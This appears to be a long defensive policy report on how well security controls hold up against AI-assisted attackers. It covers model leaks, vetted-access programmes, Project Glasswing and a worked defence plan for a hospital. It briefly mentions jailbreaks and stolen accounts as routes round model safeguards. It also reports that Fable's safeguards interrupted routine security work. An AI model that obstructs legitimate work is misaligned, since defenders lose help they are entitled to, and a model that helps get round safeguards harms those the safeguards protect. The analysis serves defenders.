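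Many organisations also leave gaps in common controls. Verizon found that only 23 per cent of suppliers with missing or badly configured MFA on their cloud accounts fully fixed the problem. Suppliers resolved half of the MFA findings within a month, but took almost eight months to resolve half of those about weak passwords and excessive permissions.

### Insurance claims

Insurers know which companies made claims and what security those companies had when they bought cover. The *Breach Impact Study* covers 69,683 US claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, of which 38,181 led to recorded losses. The median loss was about $83,000, and one claim in ten exceeded $920,000. These are minimum figures because insurance does not cover every cost. They can help planners estimate what incidents cost, but they don't measure the effect of controls.

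*Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by removing unneeded services and insecure settings, were less than a fifth as likely to suffer an incident. Those that patched serious flaws within a week had about half the risk. MFA was associated with a 1.4-fold reduction in risk, but only in companies that required it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

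These ratios do not show what a company would gain by adding a control, because companies with one good control usually have others. Suppose there are 500 well-run companies with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a breach, and 500 badly run ones with a 10 per cent chance. If 400 of the well-run companies and 100 of the badly run ones use a product that does nothing, the expected yearly breach rate is 3.6 per cent among its users and 8.4 per cent among the other companies.

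| | Companies | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the product | 400 well run, 100 badly run | 8 + 10 = 18 | 3.6% |
| Without it | 100 well run, 400 badly run | 2 + 40 = 42 | 8.4% |

The useless product appears to cut breaches by more than half. Comparing well-run companies only with one another would show that it has no effect, but a questionnaire cannot fully measure how well a company is run. Companies also fill in the questionnaires themselves and may exaggerate to get cheaper insurance.

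The bias can also make a detection product look worse than it is. A company that buys one after a break-in may still be an easy target, and the product may uncover incidents that other companies never notice.

The insurer Coalition scans its policyholders' systems from outside rather than relying on companies' own answers. In its 2024 claims report, businesses that exposed a particular type of Cisco firewall to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those that didn't. Attackers can get in through an exposed firewall, but companies that expose an old one probably neglect other things too, so removing it might not cut the risk by four-fifths.

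Microsoft's 99 per cent and Marsh McLennan's 1.4-fold reduction can both be right, because Microsoft's figure is for accounts and Marsh McLennan's is for companies. An intruder whom MFA keeps out of an account can still exploit a flaw in the company's firewall. In Verizon's data, 13 per cent of breaches start with login abuse and 16 per cent with phishing. If MFA stopped all of these and attackers didn't switch to other methods, breaches would fall by 29 per cent, which is a 1.4-fold reduction. The close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows why near-perfect protection of logins reduces an organisation's breaches by much less.

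### Endpoint detection

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products watch computers for suspicious behaviour, and can block a program or cut a machine off. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) summarises the independent research on them. In a test of eleven commercial products against four realistic attack scenarios, most neither blocked nor logged the majority of attacks. A separate analysis in 2024 found that three suppliers' detection rules covered about 48 to 55 per cent of a standard list of attack techniques. Attackers can still escape detection by carrying out a covered technique in an unexpected way.

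Defenders also have to pick out real attacks from a large number of alerts. A four-year study of security teams found 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or about two to thirteen, came from real attacks.

Prinos and Brush also tested an automated attacker against Microsoft Defender on a network of eight machines. They work for Horizon3.ai, which makes the attacking program. AI agents adjusted Defender's rules between attacks, but those rules produced only about 1 per cent of the recorded blocks. Their real share is probably higher, because Defender reports repeated rule blocks only once an hour. Almost all the other recorded blocks came from Defender's automatic containment, which restricts accounts that an intruder appears to be using. One rule meant to catch password theft fired mostly on harmless Windows activity.

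Automatic containment was powerful but erratic. In early trials it stopped the attack so thoroughly that the researchers collected almost no data, and they had to clear old alerts before each run. Those alerts would still be there when a real intruder returned to the network. But containment restricted essentially one of the many accounts the attacker used. Its output also rose almost ninefold in two days although nobody had changed its settings, so a hospital cannot assume that it will get the same result after a successful test.

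Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software does not cover every part of a network. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders hiding in routers, remote-access devices and hypervisors (the software that runs many virtual computers on one machine), which often cannot run EDR. In cases involving one program hidden on such systems, intruders stayed for an average of 393 days, far longer than the 90 days for which many organisations keep their logs.

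Across all of Mandiant's cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and victims discovered 52 per cent of the intrusions themselves. Some criminals were already very fast without AI agents. The median time between one group gaining access and a second group taking it over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

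### Memory-safe languages

Software makers can remove some flaws before customers have to patch them. Memory-safety flaws let a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it should not touch, and attackers often use them to take control. Programs written in C and C++ are prone to these flaws, while languages such as Rust and Kotlin prevent most of them.

Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory safety flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, as developers wrote most new code in safer languages. The number of memory safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall merely because more flaws of other kinds were found.

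The developers achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. New code contains the most flaws, and people gradually find and fix flaws in code that stays in use. Google estimated that new code had 3.4 to 7.4 times as many memory-safety flaws per line as five-year-old code.

Google was measuring its own product and also improved its testing during those years, so the change of language may not explain all of the gain. But it is unusually clear how the language helps, because it rejects the mistake before the program reaches a user. It does not prevent mistakes of logic. *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers were already using only one of the flaws in Microsoft's November release, which let Outlook contact an outside address without its usual warning. A safer language would probably not have prevented that flaw.

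### Applying these results to attackers with strong AI

AI had little to do with most of the breaches in these datasets. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered its data before the release of Claude Mythos, and Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

Verizon also studied attackers who used AI. Passwork reports that Anthropic supplied data on 793 attackers it caught between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker used AI for 15 known techniques, and less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted malware involved rare techniques. Existing defences were therefore relevant to most of what these attackers did. But the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught using its models.

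The table combines each control's mechanism with its measured effect to judge how well the results should carry over.

| Control | Mechanism | Measured effect | Against strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast patching | Closes a published flaw | About half the incidents, though only as a correlation | More valuable after a patch comes out, no help before |
| MFA by code or prompt | A stolen password is not enough | About 99% fewer account break-ins | Should hold against password guessing and weaken against persuasion |
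| Hardware keys | A false website captures nothing reusable | No targeted phishing victims among Google's key-only users | Should hold, but attackers will look for a way round |
| Endpoint detection | Recognises suspicious behaviour | Most products missed most attacks in one test | Detection may weaken; the effect of automatic containment is unmeasured |
| Memory-safe languages | Prevent a class of flaws | Android's share fell from 76% to 24% | Should hold for new code |
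| Segmentation and offline backups | Remove a path to machines or data | No comparable large measurement | Mechanism should hold, size of benefit unknown |

Patching priorities may need to change most. In 2025 Microsoft marked about one in 51 of its new flaws as exploited, so it was often reasonable to wait for signs of exploitation before patching urgently. If attackers had exploited the same share of the flaws Microsoft published in 2026, they would have exploited about 109 instead of 21. The 2025 share was low partly because writing a reliable exploit took scarce expertise. A capable model could supply that expertise, so a hospital should quickly patch any serious flaw in an internet-facing system without waiting for CISA to list it.

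MFA's protection against password guessing should last, because a model that guesses the password still lacks the second factor. Its protection against persuasion is less secure, because a model could phone many help desks at once. Nobody has repeated Microsoft's study with AI callers or with agents that look for stolen tokens. Until someone does, Microsoft's 99 per cent figure supports requiring MFA everywhere but is a poor estimate of the remaining risk.

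Existing results could overstate or understate how well endpoint detection works against AI attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra built its own tools on AISI's Zero Energy range, which could evade detection rules written for familiar tools. But an agent that makes many attempts also gives an automatic system more chances to detect and block it. A useful test would run a frontier model against several commercial products with containment switched on and no reset between attempts.

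Google's finding about old code may also be a poor guide to the future. Old code looked safer because people had already found its easier flaws. A model that can search decades-old programs cheaply could find many flaws that people missed, so unsupported systems written in C or C++ may be more exposed than their record suggests. Developers who still maintain their code can use the same kind of model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

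Segmentation and offline backups are among the controls whose workings are easiest to explain, but the statistical evidence for them is some of the weakest. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now deliberately destroy backups and the systems that manage logins, and recommends keeping recovery systems separate from the main directory. This shows that attackers consider backups important, but doesn't measure how much an offline copy would have saved the average victim. Insurers could measure the benefit by recording whether each policyholder had an offline copy and had practised restoring from it, then comparing how long similar companies were out of action after an attack.

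## What an AI developer can still do after a leak

A developer's options after a leak depend mainly on where outsiders are running the model. If they use the developer's own service, through a stolen account, a dishonest partner or a jailbreak, the developer can watch them and cut them off. If they have the weights, or another company has published an equivalent model, the developer can do neither, but it can still help defenders prepare.

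### Identity checks and credentials

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved users access at three levels, each with fewer safeguards than the one before. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and confirming flaws, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 users per organisation. Specialized Access is for the few organisations that test systems such as power grids and payment networks, and allows up to 25 users each.

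How useful a stolen account is to a criminal depends heavily on its access level. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. For an ordinary account, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. On these tasks, a criminal would gain little from a stolen Defense Access login but would get the model's full ability from a Red Team Access login.

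Individual applicants must prove their identity with a government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie, while organisations must give a business registration number. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also attest that they run background checks and control their users' devices, so Anthropic relies largely on their word for these measures.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now calls Daybreak. Individual members need a physical security key holding a login that nobody can copy to another device. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members who do not comply can still use ChatGPT but drop to standard model access.

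Hardware keys do not stop an approved user from sharing access, as a contractor's employee reportedly did with Mythos. User verification can also fail, as it did at OpenAI, which found a fault in its process, removed the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

Anthropic also requires short-lived credentials for Defense Access. Until 15 December 2026, users may connect their programs to the model with API keys, which work like passwords for software, only if each key expires within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average, compared with six months for a key that lasts a year. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardened practice network took 15.4 hours, so a thief using an equally fast model could still run five such attacks in a row in that time. After 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys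 for Defense Access. It recommends a system that gives each program a temporary pass once the program proves its identity.

### Monitoring, logs and bans

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking activity found by its automated safeguards and investigators. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that this monitoring covers only Anthropic's models, and that the more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use others.

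Published cases show that abuse can last for a long time before a developer stops it.

- Anthropic (2025) described a Chinese group that used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese critical infrastructure.
- DeepSeek's alleged copying of American models went on for more than half a year.
- The outsiders who got into Mythos still had access after 16 days.
- After detecting the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic spent about ten days working out its extent, and closed accounts as it found them.

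These periods are not directly comparable, because some start with the first misuse and the last starts with its detection. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but the harm from each depends on when it began as well as when it ended. The cases show that a hospital cannot count on a developer to stop misuse within hours, although they give no reliable average.

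Even if a developer detects a leak late, it can use any logs it still has to learn what the outsiders asked for and which flaws the model found for them, then alert the makers of the affected software. Mishcon de Reya reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable. That would cover all of a 16-day intrusion but only the last month of a nine-month campaign, unless Anthropic had already set suspicious records aside. Anthropic also exempts some customers and keeps no data on their use, so a leak through one of them could leave much less to investigate.

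Revoking access stops outsiders from using the model to find more flaws, but they keep the exploits they already have. Suppose a gang found two usable flaws a day for 16 days before losing access. It would still have 32 exploits, but if the developer could identify all the flaws from its logs, software makers could start fixing them immediately.

Bans work best when returning is difficult. Someone banned from an ordinary account can sign up with another email address or go to a reseller, but getting back into a verified programme requires a new identity document or a new company, and a stolen identity may not pass a live selfie check.

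### When the model is out of reach

If outsiders have the weights or an equivalent open-weight model, the developer can still warn defenders, tell them what the model can do, and speed up repairs to flaws it has already found.

A developer whose weights have been stolen knows more about the threat than anyone else, except perhaps the thief. It can test the same model, with its safeguards off, against common products and publish which stages of an attack the model can complete. When a model's weights are released openly, any laboratory can do the same, as AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Defenders need results for specific types of defence, because a general warning that a model is dangerous does not help a hospital decide what to change.

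The developer can also use its own copy of the model to search for the software flaws a thief would find. A thief has to choose targets and pay for computing power, and the developer may have more computing power and more help from software makers. Whether this protects anyone depends on how many of the flaws get fixed.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began this work before any leak by giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The first partners included makers of operating systems, browsers and network equipment, whose fixes protect everyone who installs them.

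The organisations that joined in June work in sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, also reportedly received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

The programme has found flaws much faster than people have fixed them. The table's figures come from Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), from The Hacker News and from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

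| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws found by Anthropic and about 50 partners | More than 10,000 | – |
| 22 May | Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| 8 September | All findings in Anthropic's open-source scans | 26,153 | 202 |
| 6 October | Verified flaws found from April to July, from a survey of some partners | At least 129,000 | – |
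| 2 November | All findings in Anthropic's open-source scans | 37,966 | 217 |

The 217 fixes are 0.6 per cent of all the open-source findings in November and 3 per cent of the 7,349 that Anthropic had made public. The second figure leaves out unreported flaws, which maintainers cannot fix. In May, 14 per cent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported had been fixed.

These figures exclude repairs that partners made to their own code, which may be much quicker. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The count of open-source fixes is also unreliable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in September, while its detailed list showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the data is public, and the share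 would still be small if the number of fixes doubled.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, some fix flaws without announcing it, and many are overloaded. The 90-day period no longer explains why flaws reported in the spring remain open. Overload is probably the most important reason. Several maintainers, many of them volunteers, said they lacked capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

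Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. By November the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

Repairing flaws now matters more than discovering them. Suppose a stolen model could find 100 flaws in the software that a hospital uses. If the developer finds 80 of them first and the software's makers fix 14 per cent of those, about 89 remain. Finding all 100 at the same repair rate would leave 86, while fixing 50 per cent of the original 80 would leave 60.

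Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company announced a $35 million fund for open-source developers. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, so developers can use it to help write fixes but not to pay volunteers to check them.

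A thief who obtained Anthropic's private list of unfixed flaws would not need the model to find them, so the list needs at least as much protection as the weights. Other people may also find the same flaws independently. Findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and VulnCheck argues that this happens when reports wait too long. So far, attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic.

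### Trusted Access for Cyber and differential access

OpenAI initially planned for more users than Anthropic did. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests from vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI put less emphasis on restricting what models can do and more on checking who uses them.

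The programme now has two main levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Daybreak Red. Another model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and accepts connections only from approved network addresses. Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its October programme admits individuals, and Glasswing's members are moving to Specialized Access.

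Policy researchers call this strategy differential access, in which a developer manages access so that defenders gain more than attackers. The 2025 proposal has three levels.

- Promote access: for abilities with little risk, the developer publishes the model or actively encourages defenders to use it.
- Manage access: for riskier abilities, the developer checks users' identities, controls what each may do and monitors them.
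- Deny by default: for the most dangerous abilities, only a few carefully chosen defenders get access.

The choice depends on how capable the model is, how securely a defender could use it, and how many other people the defender's work protects. Glasswing began close to the third level, while Defense Access and Daybreak Blue resemble the second.

A leak can change which level of access makes sense. If one group has briefly used a hosted model, restrictions still keep everyone else out, so the developer has good reason to leave them in place. If the weights are on a public website, criminals can use the model freely, and restricting the original mostly hinders defenders. The developer should then quickly give many more defenders access, which is easier if it has already verified them.

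### The dispute over restricted access

Restricting access gives software makers time to repair flaws before criminals can find them, but it also leaves out defenders who need help. CISA, for example, reportedly did not have Mythos when the outsiders did. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Anthropic aims to answer Red Team applications in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. Mishcon de Reya tested Fable and found that the model's safeguards also interrupted routine security work that would not help an attacker.

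Every new partner adds people who could leak the model. If each user again has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak, and each partner has 25 users, going from 50 to 200 partners raises the chance of at least one leak from 71 to 99 per cent. A developer should therefore give access first to organisations whose work protects many others. A browser maker's repair reaches millions of people, while a hospital with the same model can mostly protect only itself.

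The hospital can still benefit without having its own access. Anthropic allows approved security firms to use its models on behalf of customers. The customers receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never see the model's raw output. Ten firms with 25 users each could test hundreds of hospitals with only 250 people holding access, while giving 300 hospitals 25 users each would add 7,500 users. The firms would become attractive targets, and hospitals would have to pay them, but this would reduce the conflict between helping defenders and preventing leaks.

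Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details needed to check its claims. If other models find the same flaws, restricting Mythos gains little time. Anthropic says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, but are worse at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into working attacks. Results from AISI's practice networks support the claim about working attacks, since Mythos Preview completed attacks there that earlier models could not. It is therefore easier to justify restricting a model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them.

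Supporters of open models object to the approval process. A defender can download an open-weight model without applying for access, as Hugging Face's responders did, and keep using it regardless of what the developer or a government decides. The customers who lost access to Fable and Mythos in June would have been able to keep using an open-weight model.

Critics reply that attackers get the same freedom, without logs or bans, and that nobody can reverse a mistaken release. Criminals can also start using a new model the same day, while a hospital may need months to install the resulting patches. This is a strong argument for delaying the release of an ability that no open model has yet, but it becomes much weaker once one does. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5, withholding that older model from defenders would no longer keep much from criminals. A delay can still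 be justified for newer, stronger models.

### What a leak notice should contain

Defenders can act on a warning only if it helps them decide something. The table lists what a useful notice would contain.

| Information | Decision it helps defenders make |
|---|---|
| Which stages of an attack the model can complete, and whether it finds unknown flaws | Whether faster patching is enough, or some services must come off the internet |
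| Route of the leak, and whether the developer has cut off access | Whether emergency measures can end or need to become permanent |
| First and last known dates of access | How far back to search their own logs |
| Safeguards that still apply | How strong an attacker to prepare for |
| Products in which the outsiders looked for flaws | Which systems to patch or isolate first |
| Network addresses, tools and other traces | What to search for |
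| What remains unknown, and the date of the next update | How long to keep precautions in place |

Some details should stay private at first. Naming an unpatched flaw would help other criminals, so the developer should tell the software's maker privately. It can still publish the route, the dates and the model's abilities within a day or two, and add the rest once patches are available. Developers should also avoid sending too many notices. If Anthropic issued one for each of the 16 or so accounts it bans in a typical week, hospitals would soon ignore them. It would be better to send notices only for leaks of a restricted model or of an account with most safeguards removed.

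Existing commitments require much less than this. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, published in full as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signatories to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. But they only "recognize the value of" better reporting on serious incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on them would help. Developers promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which would cover a model used through a stolen account but not a copy run from stolen weights. The text mentions the risk of people removing a model's safeguards but not stolen or leaked models, and it sets no reporting deadlines.

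*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the agreement as too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The companies include Anthropic and OpenAI but none of the six Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of copying American models.

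The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by legally requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Neither the Act nor the Paris Call provides for warning a hospital directly. The declaration describes information sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. A hospital would therefore depend on its national cyber security agency to pass on a warning before the attackers reached it, with enough detail to act on.

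## A worked defensive plan for one organisation

This section uses the evidence to plan defences for an invented regional hospital group with four hospitals and 4,000 staff. Anyone on the internet can reach 90 of its services, including the patient portal, staff email and some old test servers. The group installs patches every 14 days, but it has 20 devices, mostly scanners and laboratory analysers, that nobody can patch. Its six-person security team has £350,000 for new work in the first year and starts planning on 7 December 2026. The group's prices and staff times are also invented, so another organisation would have to use its own.

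The team can draw on six sets of advice. The NCSC published its post on 1 December, in response to the Zero Energy results. The Five Eyes agencies wrote their June statement for executives; it is also available as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*. Three sets came out in April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview: Anthropic's own, Singapore's, and NCSC-NZ's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026). *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mostly contains proposals for the US government.

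| Source | Date | Audience | Most specific demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | 1 December 2026 | All organisations | Patch internet-facing systems within hours |
| Five Eyes agencies | June 2026 | Executives and boards | Five actions, with no deadlines |
| NCSC-NZ | 23 April 2026 | Senior leaders and network defenders | Questions for leaders to put to their security team |
| CSA Singapore | 15 April 2026 | Security teams | Respond to a stolen login within minutes |
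| Anthropic | 10 April 2026 | Mainly organisations with a security team | Patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit |
| CSIS | June 2026 or later | US policymakers | Strengthen defences within the next few months |

The six agree on most of the basics but differ more over deadlines. The NCSC, which wrote last, sets the shortest deadline for patching.

### Step 1: Fix the attacker to plan for

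The team plans for two attackers. The everyday attacker uses a cheap open-weight model or resold access and looks for familiar weaknesses, as in the autumn attacks. The strong attacker has a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, and can sometimes use a flaw that has no patch. At that model's median cost of $168 per attempt on Zero Energy, $10,000 would pay for about 60, so the group cannot assume it is too unimportant to attack.

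The NCSC, quoted by KBY Technologies, thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks. It is most worried about those that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, or its own more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It also warns against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Zorz reports that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so a gang with some skill might do better than the models did alone.

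The sources give different dates for the strong attacker's arrival. Anthropic wrote in April that models would find vast numbers of old flaws within 24 months. CSIS reports that, by most assessments, China already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year. The Five Eyes agencies describe the timeline in months. The NCSC expects open models to match the Zero Energy results during 2027.

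KBY Technologies cites a lag of four to six months between the best closed models and open ones. At that rate, open models would match a November 2026 release between March and May 2027. The team therefore sets a deadline of 1 March, which gives it 12 weeks. It will also review its assumptions every three months, because the NCSC considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

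For its calculations, the team assumes that an exploit appears half a day after a patch and that an intruder can take over the network about five hours after getting in. Both assumptions are pessimistic, but the second is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

### Step 2: List what must keep running

Government guidance on isolation covers how to keep an organisation going while its computers are down in more detail than the six sets of advice, which barely cover it. The American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) describes CI Fortify, a programme under which operators prepare to disconnect from suppliers and business networks so that essential services can continue. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for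 isolation*, CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation for weeks to months, and to assume that phone lines, internet connections and suppliers may all be unreliable.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to prepare to isolate vital operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment) for three months while maintaining critical services. Three months is realistic for a hospital's ventilation and bedside monitors, but not for referrals from family doctors, which arrive over the internet. The group adopts the three-month target for equipment that keeps patients alive and a two-week target for everything else on its list.

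The security team cannot write the list alone, because only clinical staff know how long a ward can manage with paper records. Together they record a fallback for each service and how long it would last.

| Service | Fallback | How long the fallback works |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Bedside monitors that work without the network | 3 months |
| Emergency department | Paper records and printed medicine lists | 3 days |
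| Pharmacy | Printed stock lists and dosing guides | 2 days |
| Blood laboratory | Staff phone results through or carry them by hand | 12 hours |
| Outpatient clinics | Appointment lists printed the night before | 1 day |

They then trace what each service depends on. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* lists dependencies that planners may overlook, such as the directory, the service that sets computers' clocks and the system that turns names into network addresses. A laboratory analyser may work without the internet until its clock drifts or it fails to renew a licence online. The only reliable way to find such problems is to disconnect a machine for a day and see what stops.

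The group keeps the finished list on paper. Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* reports that the NCSC recommends storing response plans offline and arranging other ways to communicate. After WannaCry, NHS staff had to improvise with their own phones.

### Step 3: Mark each control and name what covers its failure

Of the six sources, Anthropic distinguishes most clearly between barriers and friction. Singapore's agency, NCSC-NZ and the Five Eyes agencies instead recommend several layers of defence, and Singapore adds that no single failure should bring down everything. The team combines these ideas by marking each control as a barrier, friction or detection, and noting what would still protect patients if that control failed.

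| Control | Class | Likely way to fail | What covers the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | Barrier | Someone finds a flaw in the gateway | Each service behind it checks the user's login again |
| Isolated network for scanners | Barrier from office computers | An intruder takes over the image archive | A switch that staff can use to disconnect the scanners |
| Hardware key | Barrier against phishing | A caller persuades the help desk to reset an account | The help desk checks identity in person |
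| Limit on password guesses | Friction | An agent keeps trying slowly | An alert after repeated failures |
| Endpoint detection | Detection | The attacker uses unfamiliar tools | Decoy accounts that no employee uses |
| Offline backup | Barrier against remote deletion | The copy turns out to be damaged | Older copies and a practised restore |

If the gateway, the scanner network's firewall and the detection software all accept the same administrator's login, one stolen login defeats three of the defences in the table. The team looks for such overlaps and gives the firewall and the detection software separate administrator accounts.

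Rows marked "detection" need a test, because a product's settings don't show which attacks it will detect. Anthropic suggests running a handful of small, harmless attack simulations from a free public library and checking which ones appear in the existing logs. The test takes an afternoon. Anthropic recommends first closing any gaps in detecting lateral movement and stolen logins.

### Step 4: Remove exposure

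All five sets of operational advice recommend exposing less to the internet. The NCSC puts this first and asks each organisation to check whether it knows what it exposes, maintains it fast enough, can detect suspicious activity on it, and can isolate and recover it. CSA Singapore tells organisations to disconnect development and test systems immediately if they cannot strictly control access to them. Anthropic suggests that organisations look up their own addresses in public indexes of internet-visible systems, since attackers can do the same.

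The hospital group finds that 24 of its 90 services no longer have users and switches them off. It moves another 36, which only staff use, behind its existing remote-access gateway, as the NCSC recommends for many systems. The other 30 include the gateway, the patient portal and email. The team names an owner for each and arranges to patch it within a day.

Suppose a flaw affects all 90 services, for instance because they share a component. One service exposed for one day counts as one service-day. If an exploit appears after half a day and the organisation patches the services after 14 days, each service is exposed for 13.5 days, for a total of 1,215 service-days. The table also gives the result for a zero-day that attackers use for ten days before the patch comes out.

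| Arrangement | Exploit appears half a day after the patch | Attackers use the flaw ten days before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 90 services, patched in 14 days | 1,215 service-days | 2,160 service-days |
| 30 services, patched in 14 days | 405 | 720 |
| 90 services, patched in 1 day | 45 | 990 |
| 30 services, patched in 1 day | 15 | 330 |

Fast patching helps more when a patch is available before the attack, and closing services helps more against zero-day attacks. An organisation that expected only the everyday attacker could put most of its effort into patching, but to defend against the strong attacker it needs to do both.

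The 15 service-days cover only the services an outsider can reach directly. If the 36 services behind the gateway stay on the 14-day cycle, they add 486 service-days of exposure to attackers who get through it. The team accepts this for the first few months, but patches the gateway before anything else. This matches earlier NCSC advice, reported in National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, to prioritise the network's edge and critical security systems when staff are short.

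The group's old cycle was acceptable by ordinary standards. In a May article about the coming wave of patches, the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) described a 14-day window as a hard requirement. A group could meet that requirement exactly and still have all 1,215 service-days of exposure.

#### The risks of patching in a day

The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warns that faster patching could itself cause operational problems if testing and recovery do not adapt (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). Anthropic puts more emphasis on delay, which it calls "the primary risk", but it recommends installing patches automatically only where an outage would be acceptable.

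A rough calculation shows when to rush a patch and when to test it first. Suppose a rushed patch breaks a service 2 per cent of the time and a well-tested one 0.5 per cent of the time. If an outage of the patient portal costs £20,000, rushing adds £300 to the expected cost of each patch. Waiting another 13 days to test the patch leaves the portal exposed to a break-in that would cost £2 million. Rushing is therefore cheaper if the daily chance of a break-in through the unpatched portal is above about one in 87,000. Once an exploit exists, it seems very likely that the chance is higher than that.

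An outage of a system that controls treatment might do harm equivalent to £1 million. The threshold then rises to about one in 1,700 a day, and the group would do better to isolate the system while it tests the patch. Singapore's agency recommends testing compatibility in advance on a separate copy, which makes fast patching safer. The hospital group keeps such copies for its ten most important systems. For the others, it installs each urgent patch on a few machines and waits four hours before continuing. It has rehearsed how to undo the change.

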